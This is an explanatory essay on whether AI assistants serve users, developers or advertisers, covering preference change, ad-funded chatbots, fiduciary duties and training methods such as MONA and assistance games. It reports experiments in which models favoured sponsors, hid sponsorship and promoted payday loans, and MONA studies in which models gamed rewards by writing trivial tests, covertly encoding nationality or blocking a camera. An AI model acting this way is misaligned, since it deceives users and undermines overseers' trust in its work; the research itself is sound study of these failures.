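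Lang's example is a lapsed vegetarian who asks whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser mentions the user's hope of giving up meat, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user may have changed their mind, or the user may still hold the value but disown it because it is hard to live up to. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but someone making excuses could say either.

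Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user each give reasons for their claims about the user's values, and the adviser may question the user but not overrule them. The adviser can point to a pattern in past behaviour, and the user can explain what has happened in their life. The more sudden, important and poorly explained a change is, the more explanation the adviser asks for before revising its view of those values. If the user feels they have betrayed themselves, that suggests a lapse, while feeling distant from the old value suggests a real change, though neither is conclusive.

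For Alice, this would mean asking whether the fast food is an exception or a new plan, reminding her what she asked for earlier and why, and placing the order if she still wants the food. If she has recovered, she can say so in one sentence. If she has had a bad day, the assistant can order the food without concluding that she has stopped caring about her health. This treats her earlier request as a reason to check with her, which seems about right for a wish she once held firmly and may have outgrown.

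It doesn't give careful Alice the firm refusal she asked for. A delay would come closer, like the one in the phone experiment, where some participants could override their own limits after waiting a few minutes. Alice could set the length of the delay while she was being careful, and later, in a less careful mood, she could still override the limit after waiting.

Nobody has tested co-reasoning on users, and Lang acknowledges several risks. People tend to trust machines too much, even about their own values, so an adviser that tells someone they are only making excuses may convince them even when it is wrong. This is most dangerous for isolated or impressionable users, who have few other people to contradict it. Other users won't want to justify everyday choices, such as what to eat, to a computer, or will lack the patience or self-knowledge to do it well. An adviser should therefore question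 only important changes in preference.

Asking users for their reasons is weakest as a method when the assistant has produced the change. After months of soothing by the assistant, Alice could fluently and sincerely explain why she no longer worries about her diet, using arguments she learned from it. Her explanation would not reveal that the assistant had changed her mind. The assistant would need a record of its own part in persuading her, and she might need to talk to someone else, such as her doctor.

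## When does an assistant serve its developer or an advertiser instead?

Alice's careful and carefree selves disagree about fast food, but neither earns money from the order. Her assistant's developer might, if a delivery company paid it a commission on each meal. The assistant could then have a reason, unrelated to what Alice wants at any time, to encourage fast food.

Economists call this kind of arrangement a principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for them, but can't fully check the work, and the agent may have other interests. The usual example is a company whose shareholders see the annual results but not most of the managers' decisions.

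The user of an assistant is in a weaker position than a shareholder. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users can't inspect the training data, the tests or the plans for the next version. They can change their settings, hold back information or leave, but none of this protects them from decisions the developer makes for its own reasons. The assistant also answers to both the user, who gives it tasks, and the developer, who chooses its training target and standing instructions.

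In their 2025 paper "A matter of principle?", the philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as an arrangement between the AI system, its user, its developer and society, and look at what can go wrong between each pair. In what they call Type 4 misalignment, the system advances the developer's interests at the user's expense. According to Lange, they observe that the usual framings of the alignment problem tend to leave this case out. That omission makes sense if alignment means getting a system to do what its developer intended, because a Type 4 system may be doing that.

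Somebody still has to decide how much each party's claims should count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers using a set of principles to decide this, which raises the question of who would choose the principles. It favours principles that come from a fair public process, which would mean the developer doesn't choose them.

### The same paragraph from two companies

Suppose two companies train the writing assistant to maximise users' reliance on it. One wants reliance for the income it brings. The other wants its users to write better, but it can't easily measure skill and assumes that people rely on whatever is helping them. Both assistants learn to write users' paragraphs for them. The first assistant serves its developer's goal, but the second serves neither its developer's goal nor its users'.

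Users can't tell from the polished paragraph they receive whether the developer made them reliant on the assistant deliberately or by accident. Examining the software wouldn't help much, since the same reward can produce the same policy whatever the developer intended. The difference shows in how the developer responds after discovering the problem. Cursor changed Composer's reward when the agent began asking too many questions, and OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A company that profits from the fault has less reason to look for it or correct it. If a developer that had caused reliance by accident learned that its users' writing was getting worse, and kept the same training target because reliance was profitable, it would then be causing the harm deliberately.

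Better measurement could therefore be enough for the second company, but the first already has the measure it wants and would need a different incentive.

### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Advertising gives a developer an obvious reason to act against its users. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how existing models behave when the company's interests and the user's conflict. They started from the norms of cooperative conversation, which ask people to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and worked out seven ways in which an advertising assistant could break them:

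- recommending an expensive sponsored product over an equally good cheap one
- interrupting a purchase to suggest a sponsor's product
- praising the sponsor's product unduly, or lying about it
- not revealing that a recommendation is sponsored
- hiding a flaw in the sponsor's product
- sending the user to a paid service instead of doing the task
- recommending a sponsored service that would harm the user

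Most of the tests involved booking a flight. The model's standing instructions encouraged it, but didn't require it, to favour airlines whose tickets earned the booking company an extra commission. In the basic test, the model chose between a sponsored flight and a similar one that cost about half as much. Eighteen of 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials on average and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them. The table shows how often five models recommended the more expensive flight in the basic test, and how often they failed to mention the sponsorship when they brought up an alternative in this one.

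| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Didn't reveal the sponsorship of an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Good behaviour in one test didn't carry over to the other. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most likely of the five to recommend the cheaper flight, but it almost never said that an alternative was sponsored. Grok described the sponsored flight more favourably about 95% of the time, although the sponsors were chosen at random and so were no better than the other airlines. A check for false statements would have missed this, because the researchers found none about prices, durations or stopovers.

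Some models also promoted services that the user didn't need or that could hurt them. When a student asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but Gemini 3 Pro also recommended a sponsored study service 31% of the time. GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored payday lender, which makes short-term loans at very high cost, to 71% of users who needed money.

None of these models had been trained to earn advertising revenue. They were following a suggestion in their instructions within a single conversation, so the experiment shows how readily today's models will favour a sponsor when asked, but not what they would learn from months of training on revenue. Telling the models to act only in the customer's interest didn't reliably reduce the effect. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more, often in over 90%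 of trials.

### A request that nearly removed the effect

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the replies, and the rate for the same replies was 65% and 71% with two other classifiers.

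The team also varied how much commission the company earned and how much money the user had. These are the rates at which GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight:

| Commission | User has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

The user's wealth greatly affected whether GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the sponsor, but the size of the commission had almost no effect. A system trying to maximise the company's income should have favoured sponsors more when a sale earned it 20% than when it earned 1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo appears instead to have followed the instruction to favour sponsors unless the user clearly couldn't afford the product. Training on revenue could change that by rewarding the model for promoting the sales that earn the company most.

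Maier and colleagues then gave users something to say in reply. Adding one short request to the user's message could almost eliminate sponsored recommendations.

| What the user added | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
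| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

With the last request, the two OpenAI models never recommended the sponsored flight. But that request also included an instruction to choose on price, which worked nearly as well without the table. When users only asked for independent advice, a fifth of recommendations were still sponsored. Users were therefore best protected when they could say exactly what a good answer would be. They can do that for flights, but the writing assistant's user can't yet judge what good help with writing looks like.

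The harmful loans are more serious. When instructed to promote its sponsors, each OpenAI model promoted payday lending to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention of the lenders or of payday loans as promotion, even a warning, although a check of 30 replies suggested that this made little difference. They didn't try the table request here, but they argue that only safety training would help, because someone in financial distress is in no position to shop around.

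Developers also can't rely on general quality tests to reveal the problem. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to work advertisements into their replies lowered their scores on some benchmarks by only about 2%.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

Built In's *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman once called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described it as a last resort. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 31 August, they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then.

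ChatGPT shows ads to adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the rules. Each ad is labelled and separate from the answer. Ads may not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations or personal details. People on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

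In February, OpenAI said it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. By late August, the company was describing a more limited default, in which the current topic, rough location and type of device determine the ad unless the user opts in to personalisation (Pogorelec, 2026, *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*).

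EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a language model that reads the conversation and proposes suitable ads, in a system separate from the one that writes the reply. An auction then decides which ad appears. Advertisers set the most they will pay per click or per thousand views, and OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* suggests starting bids of $3 to $5 a click. The auction considers relevance as well as price, and is second-price, meaning the winner pays only what it takes to beat the runner-up.

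OpenAI doesn't give its exact formula, but such auctions commonly multiply the bid by a relevance score. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $3 and scores 0.8 for relevance, while a car company bids $4 and scores 0.5. The meal-kit company wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched the car company's 2.0.

### What the separation protects

OpenAI says that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". If this holds, it rules out most of the behaviour Wu and colleagues tested. A model without information about who the sponsors are couldn't selectively praise their flights or hide their prices. Advertisers could still buy space beside the answer, but they couldn't pay to change it.

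Users have to trust that the model's answers are independent of advertising, since they can't see how OpenAI trains or instructs it. In March 2026 the company reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but people who can't check whether an answer is independent may trust it either way.

Outsiders can at least examine who sees ChatGPT's ads. Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads from more than 127,000 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to get ads, with the odds about 18% lower for each extra $10,000 of median household income. An audit like this can detect a pattern in the ads, but detecting an effect on the answers would require comparison with a version of ChatGPT trained without any advertising business behind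 it.

The separation also covers only the influence of particular advertisers. OpenAI earns more when people see or click more ads, and they see more ads when they use ChatGPT more. An answer could raise revenue without favouring any sponsor, by prolonging the conversation or making the user more likely to come back. It could also move the conversation from a health worry, where ads aren't allowed, to shopping, where they are. There is no evidence that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to do any of this. But the GPT-4o episode showed that the company has considered return visits when choosing between models, and ads now make those visits worth more to it.

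CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, expects advertisers to become the developer's most important customers, so that the developer "starts optimizing the user-base for its advertisers' needs". The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ad delivery for the time people spend in ChatGPT. That commitment covers how ads are chosen, but leaves open what the company rewards when it trains or selects the model that writes the answers.

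More use of an assistant doesn't always earn its developer more money. OpenAI recently signed deals with two advertising technology firms to fill unused ad space, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. While some space goes unsold, an extra conversation may earn nothing. Filling that space would tie revenue more closely to use.

New ad formats could also make the separation between ads and answers less clear to users. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September 2026. Someone who clicks on an ad can talk to an agent sponsored by a business. ChatGPT's own answers may stay independent, but the user also gets advice in the same app from an assistant that works for a seller.

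### Would a subscription be better?

A subscription gives the developer different reasons to care about use. Suppose a user sends n messages a month, each of which takes k dollars of computing to answer. If each message brings in a dollars of advertising on average, the developer's monthly profit from an ad-funded user is

$$n(a-k)$$

and its profit from a subscriber who pays a monthly fee P and sees no ads is

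$$P-nk$$

The table uses invented figures of 1.5 cents for a, 1 cent for k and $20 for P.

| Messages a month | Profit from an ad-funded user | Profit from a subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | $3.00 | $14 |
| 300 | $1.50 | $17 |
| 100 | $0.50 | $19 |
| User has left | $0 | $0 |

With ads, the developer profits from every extra message as long as a is greater than k. With a subscription, each extra message lowers the developer's profit, so it has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. If the writing assistant's user learned to write and went from 300 messages a month to 100, the ad-funded developer would lose $1 a month and the subscription developer would gain $2.

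A developer that charges $17 a month loses that income if a user learns so much that they cancel. Its ideal customer seldom uses the assistant but can't imagine doing without it. A subscription therefore removes much of the incentive to prolong use, but the developer still has a strong incentive to keep people from leaving, and making them dependent is one way to do that. Being useful to them is another, and a developer that charges a fee has more to lose than one that shows ads if users conclude that the product doesn't help. OpenAI has both sets of incentives with ChatGPT Go users, who pay a monthly fee and see ads.

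Paying for an ad-free plan may not fully protect users. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chatbot company with no competitors that sets the quality, advertising and price of each plan. In this model, ads can fund a useful service for people who would otherwise have none, but quality falls in the plans that combine some advertising with a fee. Premium subscribers then have a worse alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

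In this model, a moderate limit on ads can leave users better off overall than a total ban, because a ban removes the money that supports the cheapest plans. These results depend on the assumptions that the company has no competitors and that ads make answers less useful. The model also treats users' tastes as fixed, so it covers what people pay and get but not whether the company gains by changing those tastes.

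### The case for treating developers as fiduciaries

In law, a fiduciary is someone who holds power over another person's affairs and has to use it for that person's benefit, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance. Lange, a philosopher in Munich (not the Benjamin Lang who proposed co-reasoning), argues that the developer of an assistant that people use over a long period should have the same kind of obligation.

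The argument starts from three features of the relationship between developer and user. The developer has continuing control over matters central to the user's welfare, including their time, attention and mental health. Users can't adequately protect themselves from the developer's decisions, and they come to rely on the developer as they share information and get used to the assistant.

On Lange's account, a developer is a fiduciary only if it has undertaken to act for the user. Power and vulnerability aren't enough, since employers have power over their staff without being their fiduciaries. The developer makes this undertaking by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned, which invites people to rely on it. Fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even if the contract disclaims them. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted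 with personal information would qualify, unlike a tool for a single session.

Four duties follow. The examples in the last column apply them to the writing assistant.

| Duty | What the developer must do | For the writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not put its own or anyone else's interests above the user's | Not raise reliance at the expense of the user's skill |
| Care | Use competent judgement, and look for harms that users can't see | Test whether long-term users write worse alone |
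| Good faith | Change the assistant only for purposes that fit the relationship | Not turn a tutor into a ghostwriter to increase revenue |
| Candour | Tell users what they need to know, at the start and after changes | Explain that the assistant's target is reliance |

Several duties can apply to the same decision. Care for users whom flattery might harm was a good reason for OpenAI to replace GPT-4o with a less validating model. Candour would still have required giving the people who felt they had lost a friend advance notice, an explanation and time to adjust.

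### What loyalty asks of engagement targets

Lange divides developers' measures by how they relate to the user's interests. Loyalty requires optimising feedback that tracks benefit to the user. Satisfaction is an imperfect proxy, and relying on it is at first a failure of competence, which falls under the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the proxy is failing and leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. On this view, the company that trained for reliance by mistake becomes disloyal when it discovers the mistake and keeps the target because it is profitable.

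Engagement measures tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest, because the developer benefits when the number it uses to shape the assistant rises. A trustee who invests a child's money in a business they profit from has broken the duty of loyalty even if the investment does well. Likewise, Lange argues, the developer's judgement is compromised whether or not any user comes to harm. If so, there would be no need to prove, user by user, that an assistant had changed someone for the worse, which experiments so far can't do.

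A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it can't, it must keep the conflict from affecting its decisions, and if it can't do that either, it must stop the activity. To keep the conflict out of decisions, Lange recommends separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design and train the assistant, having outsiders review the training, recording the reasons for decisions and making identifiable people answerable for them.

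OpenAI's separation of ads from answers looks like an attempt to neutralise a conflict of interest, but it addresses advertisers' interest in what ChatGPT recommends, not OpenAI's own interest in how much people use it. That second interest is harder to isolate. A financial adviser's commission is distinct from the advice, whereas training an assistant on retention builds the company's interest into how it replies. Lange concludes that if developers can't separate the two, they must stop optimising for retention or revenue in ways that affect users.

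This is a demanding conclusion, and Lange doesn't make entirely clear how far it extends. Lange allows companies to make a profit and consider commercial factors, but not to act on those factors in ways that sacrifice the user's interests to the developer's. Yet Lange also treats the conflict between those interests as a breach in itself. A developer that used return visits only to check whether people found its product useful could therefore meet the first standard but violate the second.

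To fulfil the duty of loyalty, the developer also has to know what the user's interests are. The duty would forbid a commission on Alice's fast food from influencing the assistant, but it doesn't determine whether the assistant should serve her earlier or her later self.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lange builds on the legal scholar Jack Balkin's 2016 proposal that online companies that hold people's data should count as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen published a sustained critique of the idea in 2019. In Lange's summary, they object that the conflict is structural, that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale, and that the label could pre-empt stronger measures.

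A doctor can usually treat a patient well and still get paid. If a company that makes its money by holding people's attention had a duty of loyalty to its users, that duty would conflict with the interest its whole business depends on. The company might have to either break the duty or give up its main source of income, and a court or regulator could be tempted to interpret the duty so loosely that the company had to do neither.

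A duty of loyalty is difficult to enforce when ChatGPT has more than a billion users and a trustee has only a few beneficiaries. Its users' interests differ, and most would never find out that a decision had gone against them. Lawmakers who believed the duty had solved the problem might also not go on to restrict targeted advertising or break up dominant companies, which would change the incentives directly.

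Lange replies by proposing narrower duties. They would apply only where people use an assistant over a long period and come to rely on it, not to every online platform. They would require changes inside companies, such as independent review, and wouldn't depend on individual users going to court. Lange presents them as an addition to regulation and competition policy, not a replacement.

The reply is strongest on the last objection, since nothing in the proposal prevents a government from also limiting advertising. It is weaker on scale, because the proposal covers general-purpose assistants that people use for months. It could therefore still apply to hundreds of millions of users, and Lange leaves conflicts between those users to later work.

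Lange accepts that the conflict is structural, so the proposal ends with a requirement to stop if nothing else works. A defender could add that the law already makes companies do things that reduce their profits, such as recalling dangerous cars, so a clash with the business model isn't a decisive argument against a duty. But recall laws work because outsiders can establish that a car's brakes fail. To establish that an assistant is disloyal, reviewers would need to see what the developer trained it to maximise and why the developer chose one version over another. Lange wants these reviewers to be independent and free to publish what they find about harms to users, but unless a law requires it, each company would decide whether to let them in.

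## How could an assistant be trained to serve the user over the long run?

Reviewers would need some idea of what a good training target looks like before they could judge whether a particular one serves users' interests. Researchers disagree about what makes a target good, including how far into the future it should extend.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue that today's training targets are too short-term. They use "alignment myopia" for training that relies on people's immediate reactions to replies. Those reactions reflect the speed, relief and confidence that users feel at once, but not harms that build up slowly. For example, the paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. *Position* makes a similar argument and proposes that every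 provider offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for long-term well-being.

The argument about influence seems to support shorter horizons instead, since turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist increased total reward only at horizons of three steps or more.

Both arguments can be right, because the horizon sets only how far ahead rewards are counted. The developer still has to decide what to measure and who judges it, and consider whether the system could raise its score by changing the user. Recommender companies lengthened the horizon without resolving these questions. Denton and colleagues point out that when platforms moved from clicks to "long-term value", they mostly defined value as retention or sustained engagement.

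The table applies these questions to four possible targets for the writing assistant, all of which look about 90 days ahead.

| Target | Who judges | How changing the user could raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences the user takes from the assistant | Nobody, since software counts them | By making the user dependent |
| The user's satisfaction on day 90 | The user as they have become | By lowering what the user expects of their own writing |
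| Quality of what the user writes alone on day 90 | A grader who doesn't know which assistant the user had | By making the user write better, or more to the grader's taste |
| A teacher's daily forecast of how much that day's help will improve the user's writing | The teacher | It couldn't, because the teacher gives the score before the user changes |

The third target rewards the assistant for changing the user in the way the user asked for. A long horizon is therefore dangerous when the score also rises with changes the user would have good reason to reject.

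### An overseer who looks ahead

The teacher's forecast is an example of a method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action only with

$$r^I + r^A$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. What actually happens later has no effect on the score. The system can still learn plans that take months to pay off, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

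This does much to settle the dispute about horizons. Ordinary chatbot training already optimises one reply at a time, so by Denton and colleagues' diagnosis it lacks a judge who looks ahead. The influence argument concerns systems that receive the later rewards. MONA adds a judge who looks ahead without letting the system receive those rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA by giving two versions of a model the same rewards and changing only whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid test cases, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write test cases so simple that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on thorough tests that the researchers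 had held back.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a teacher's finances more sceptically if she was English than if she was Welsh, and then used the difference to decide. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality.

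The slanted summary earned no reward by itself and helped only at the next step. Making a writer dependent works the same way, since the early irritation leads to gains only later. Under MONA, those later gains would not count towards the earlier actions, so the strategy would never be worthwhile, however long the user stayed.

For the writing assistant, the overseer could be an experienced teacher who knows that the user wants to write better, or a model trained on teachers' judgements and given that goal. If the teacher gave 8 points to an explanation and 4 to a rewritten paragraph, the assistant would learn to explain. For a user with a deadline, the teacher could give points for speed instead.

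The assistant could then be only about as far-sighted as the teacher. If an unfamiliar method worked better than anything the teacher would recognise, MONA would not train the assistant to use it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant.

Using real results to improve the teacher's forecasts can bring the original problem back. In the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and its result became the approval score. The hidden use of nationality returned. Similarly, if a developer kept retraining the teacher model to predict users' reliance on day 90, the assistant would again be optimising reliance over 90 days. Retraining the teacher to predict how well users write unaided would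 also lead the assistant to optimise over the long run, but for a much better measure.

An overseer that is itself a trained model may also be too weak to teach much. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to a small game from the original research, in which an agent can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In that research, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect overseer, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's runs lasted at most about 3,000 training steps, against roughly a million in the original, so the agent had probably learned too little to do the task or to cheat.

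Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA also can't fix sycophancy, because a flattering reply can win approval in a single step. The assistant could learn to write explanations that only look instructive to the overseer. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems and would rather have developers watch for bad behaviour and correct the reward. This works only if developers notice the behaviour in time, which is less certain when a user loses a skill over months but remains satisfied.

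### Removing the reward for changing the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) is an earlier proposal that keeps the long horizon but removes one way for the system to earn reward. It starts by defining a part of the world as delicate if designers can't easily specify what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by deliberately changing it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

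A path-specific objective scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would have done anyway:

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here a is the action, U is the total reward, and Z is what the delicate part would have been if the system had taken some default action, ā.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific calculation treats the person as still standing there, so pushing them gains nothing, and the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Similarly, an assistant could adapt when a user's tastes change, but would have no reason to change them itself.

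The method would reverse the ranking of the two writing policies, even if the developer kept measuring reliance. Suppose the developer treats the user's skill and habits as delicate, and calculates each day's reliance as if the user had not changed since day one. The rewriting policy still scores 0.6 × 90 = 54. The explaining policy scores 0.7 × 90 = 63 instead of 42, because the fall in reliance as the user learns no longer lowers its score.

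However, the assistant also gets no credit for what the user learns. If the user had found explanations tiresome and relied on the explaining policy for only half of their sentences on day one, that policy would have scored 45 and lost, however much the user learned from it. A path-specific objective can therefore stop a bad measure from rewarding dependence without making the measure a good one.

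It is also hard to calculate, because nobody can observe how the user of day one would have reacted to a suggestion on day 60. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt explain that experiments alone generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step, so a developer would need a simulation or extra assumptions. They suggest freezing the delicate part at its starting value, forecasting how it would naturally change, or simulating a default policy that the developer trusts. With each option, the developer must still decide what would have happened without the assistant.

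The researchers tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulation of a news recommender. The path-specific scores slowed the drift in users' interests, caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But they didn't stop the drift, because simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests a little.

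The method therefore protects users only if the system is unlikely to harm them by accident, a condition the paper calls stability. A path-specific objective removes only the incentive to shift a user's preferences, whereas the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested lowers the score for the shift itself. A convenient writing assistant might leave its user out of practice without any incentive to do so, much as ChatGPT may have replaced small exchanges between people by answering their questions.

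### Learning what the user wants

MONA and path-specific objectives both leave the developer to choose the target. In an assistance game, the target is the user's own goal, and the assistant has to work out what that is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, describe a game in which a person and an assistant act together to maximise the same total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

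At each step t, the reward R depends on the situation s, the human's action, the assistant's action and the goal θ, which only the human can see. The discount factor is γ. The human's approval isn't part of the sum, so the assistant can't raise its score by persuading the human that bad work is good. Because the assistant is unsure of the goal, it also has a reason to watch what the human does and learn from corrections.

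Researchers had previously solved only toy versions of such games. Laidlaw and colleagues built a larger one based on the video game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. The team's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separately learns to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses these predictions to look ahead. Working with a simulated human, it built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%.

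Real people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might learn to keep the human from building so that it could place the blocks instead. Measuring a writing assistant by the share of sentences it contributes creates the same incentive. An assistance game would instead credit it with everything the two achieved, including sentences the user wrote alone.

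For the writing assistant, the user's hidden goal might be to finish a report or to become a better writer, and "fix this paragraph" fits both. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, REVOIR, for deciding when to ask the user a clarifying question. The assistant estimates how much better it could do with an answer, subtracts a penalty for bothering the user, and asks only if asking is still better than acting at once.

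Suppose an assistant is unsure which of two goals a user has. Helping with the right goal is worth 10 to the user, helping with the wrong one is worth 2, and asking first reduces that value by 1. If the two goals seem equally likely, acting at once is worth 6 on average and asking is worth 9, so the assistant should ask. Once it is 90% sure of the goal, acting is worth 9.2 on average and asking is still worth 9, so it should act without asking.

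In tests on planning household tasks, REVOIR satisfied between 56% and 59% of simulated users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. According to REVOIR, asking first often brought no benefit when users could easily correct an answer afterwards.

These results show that assistants can handle uncertainty about a task, but the long-run problem is harder, partly because the reward is harder to calculate. The researchers could calculate it here because they had the plan of the house. To train a chatbot the same way, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play a user with a written task and another judge whether the assistant completed it. The judge would see the real goal, so the assistant wouldn't benefit from fooling the simulated user, though it might still benefit from fooling the judge.

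The game also assumes that the user's goal is fixed from the start. An assistant built on that assumption would treat a change of mind as evidence of what the user had wanted all along. That could lock users into old preferences, or lead the assistant to mistake a passing mood for a lasting preference. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD allows for several versions of the user, but it often leaves the assistant with nothing to do.

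Finally, assistance games are hard to solve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents efficient methods for a repeated version of the game that are guaranteed to approach about 63% of the best possible joint result. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. This limit applies to guarantees across all such games, and an assistant could do better in a particular one.

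Another approach avoids guessing the user's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) proposes training an assistant to write only what is predictable and to stop where the person has a real choice to make. The method finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to offer it. The assistant would write routine code and leave design decisions to the programmer. In a word processor, it might complete "I look forward to" and leave the argument to the writer. This suits someone who already writes well, but a beginner may need practice writing the sentences that an assistant can easily predict.

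### Signals other than engagement

All these methods need some evidence of what is good for the user. *Position* suggests asking consenting users, days or weeks after a conversation, whether they regret what they did or have made progress towards their goals. Researchers could combine their answers with established questionnaires on life satisfaction.

The paper's example is a user who keeps asking what a romantic interest's ambiguous signals mean. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time and may even be true. Repeated over several weeks, it can lead the user to put off assessing the situation honestly, and rating each reply separately would not reveal this.

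*Position* describes three kinds of training signal that might teach an assistant to serve the user over the long run. The first needs the fewest resources and scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty. The second needs more and uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. The third needs the most and compares whole histories, and it ranks higher those in which people end up with less regret or greater clarity.

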